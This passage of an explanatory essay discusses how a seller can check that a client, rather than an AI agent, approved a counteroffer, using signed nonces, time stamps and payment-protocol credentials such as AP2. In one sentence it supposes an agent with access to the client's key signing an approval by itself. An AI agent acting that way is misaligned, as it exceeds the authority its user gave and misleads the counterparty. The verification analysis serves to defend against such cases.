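When the truth of the claim matters, the seller can ask for a signed, time-stamped approval. Suppose the seller includes a long random number in its $62,000 offer, and the client uses a key on their phone to sign a message containing that number and the words "counter at $58,000". The signature shows that someone with access to the key approved this counteroffer and that the message hasn't been altered since. It also shows that the approval came after the offer, because nobody could have known the number earlier. A time stamp from an independent service shows that the approval existed before the agent replied. A delay can be evidence for or against that order of events, but it can't tie an approval to a particular offer. The signature doesn't show whether the client read the terms or tapped without looking, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. An assistant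 may have been holding the phone, or an agent with access to the key could have signed by itself.

The seller also has to check what a signature covers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed credentials for purchases with or without a human present. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that a version released in April 2026 added payments without a human present. A valid credential may therefore record standing authority the user gave last week. In Luitel's proposed system, the agent's provider signs the record after the user approves a structured version of the request, so a seller that relies on the record also has to trust the provider.

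Even a fresh signature from a client who read every word shows only that the client agreed to offer $58,000. The client may be willing to pay $61,000, and the seller still has to bargain to find out.
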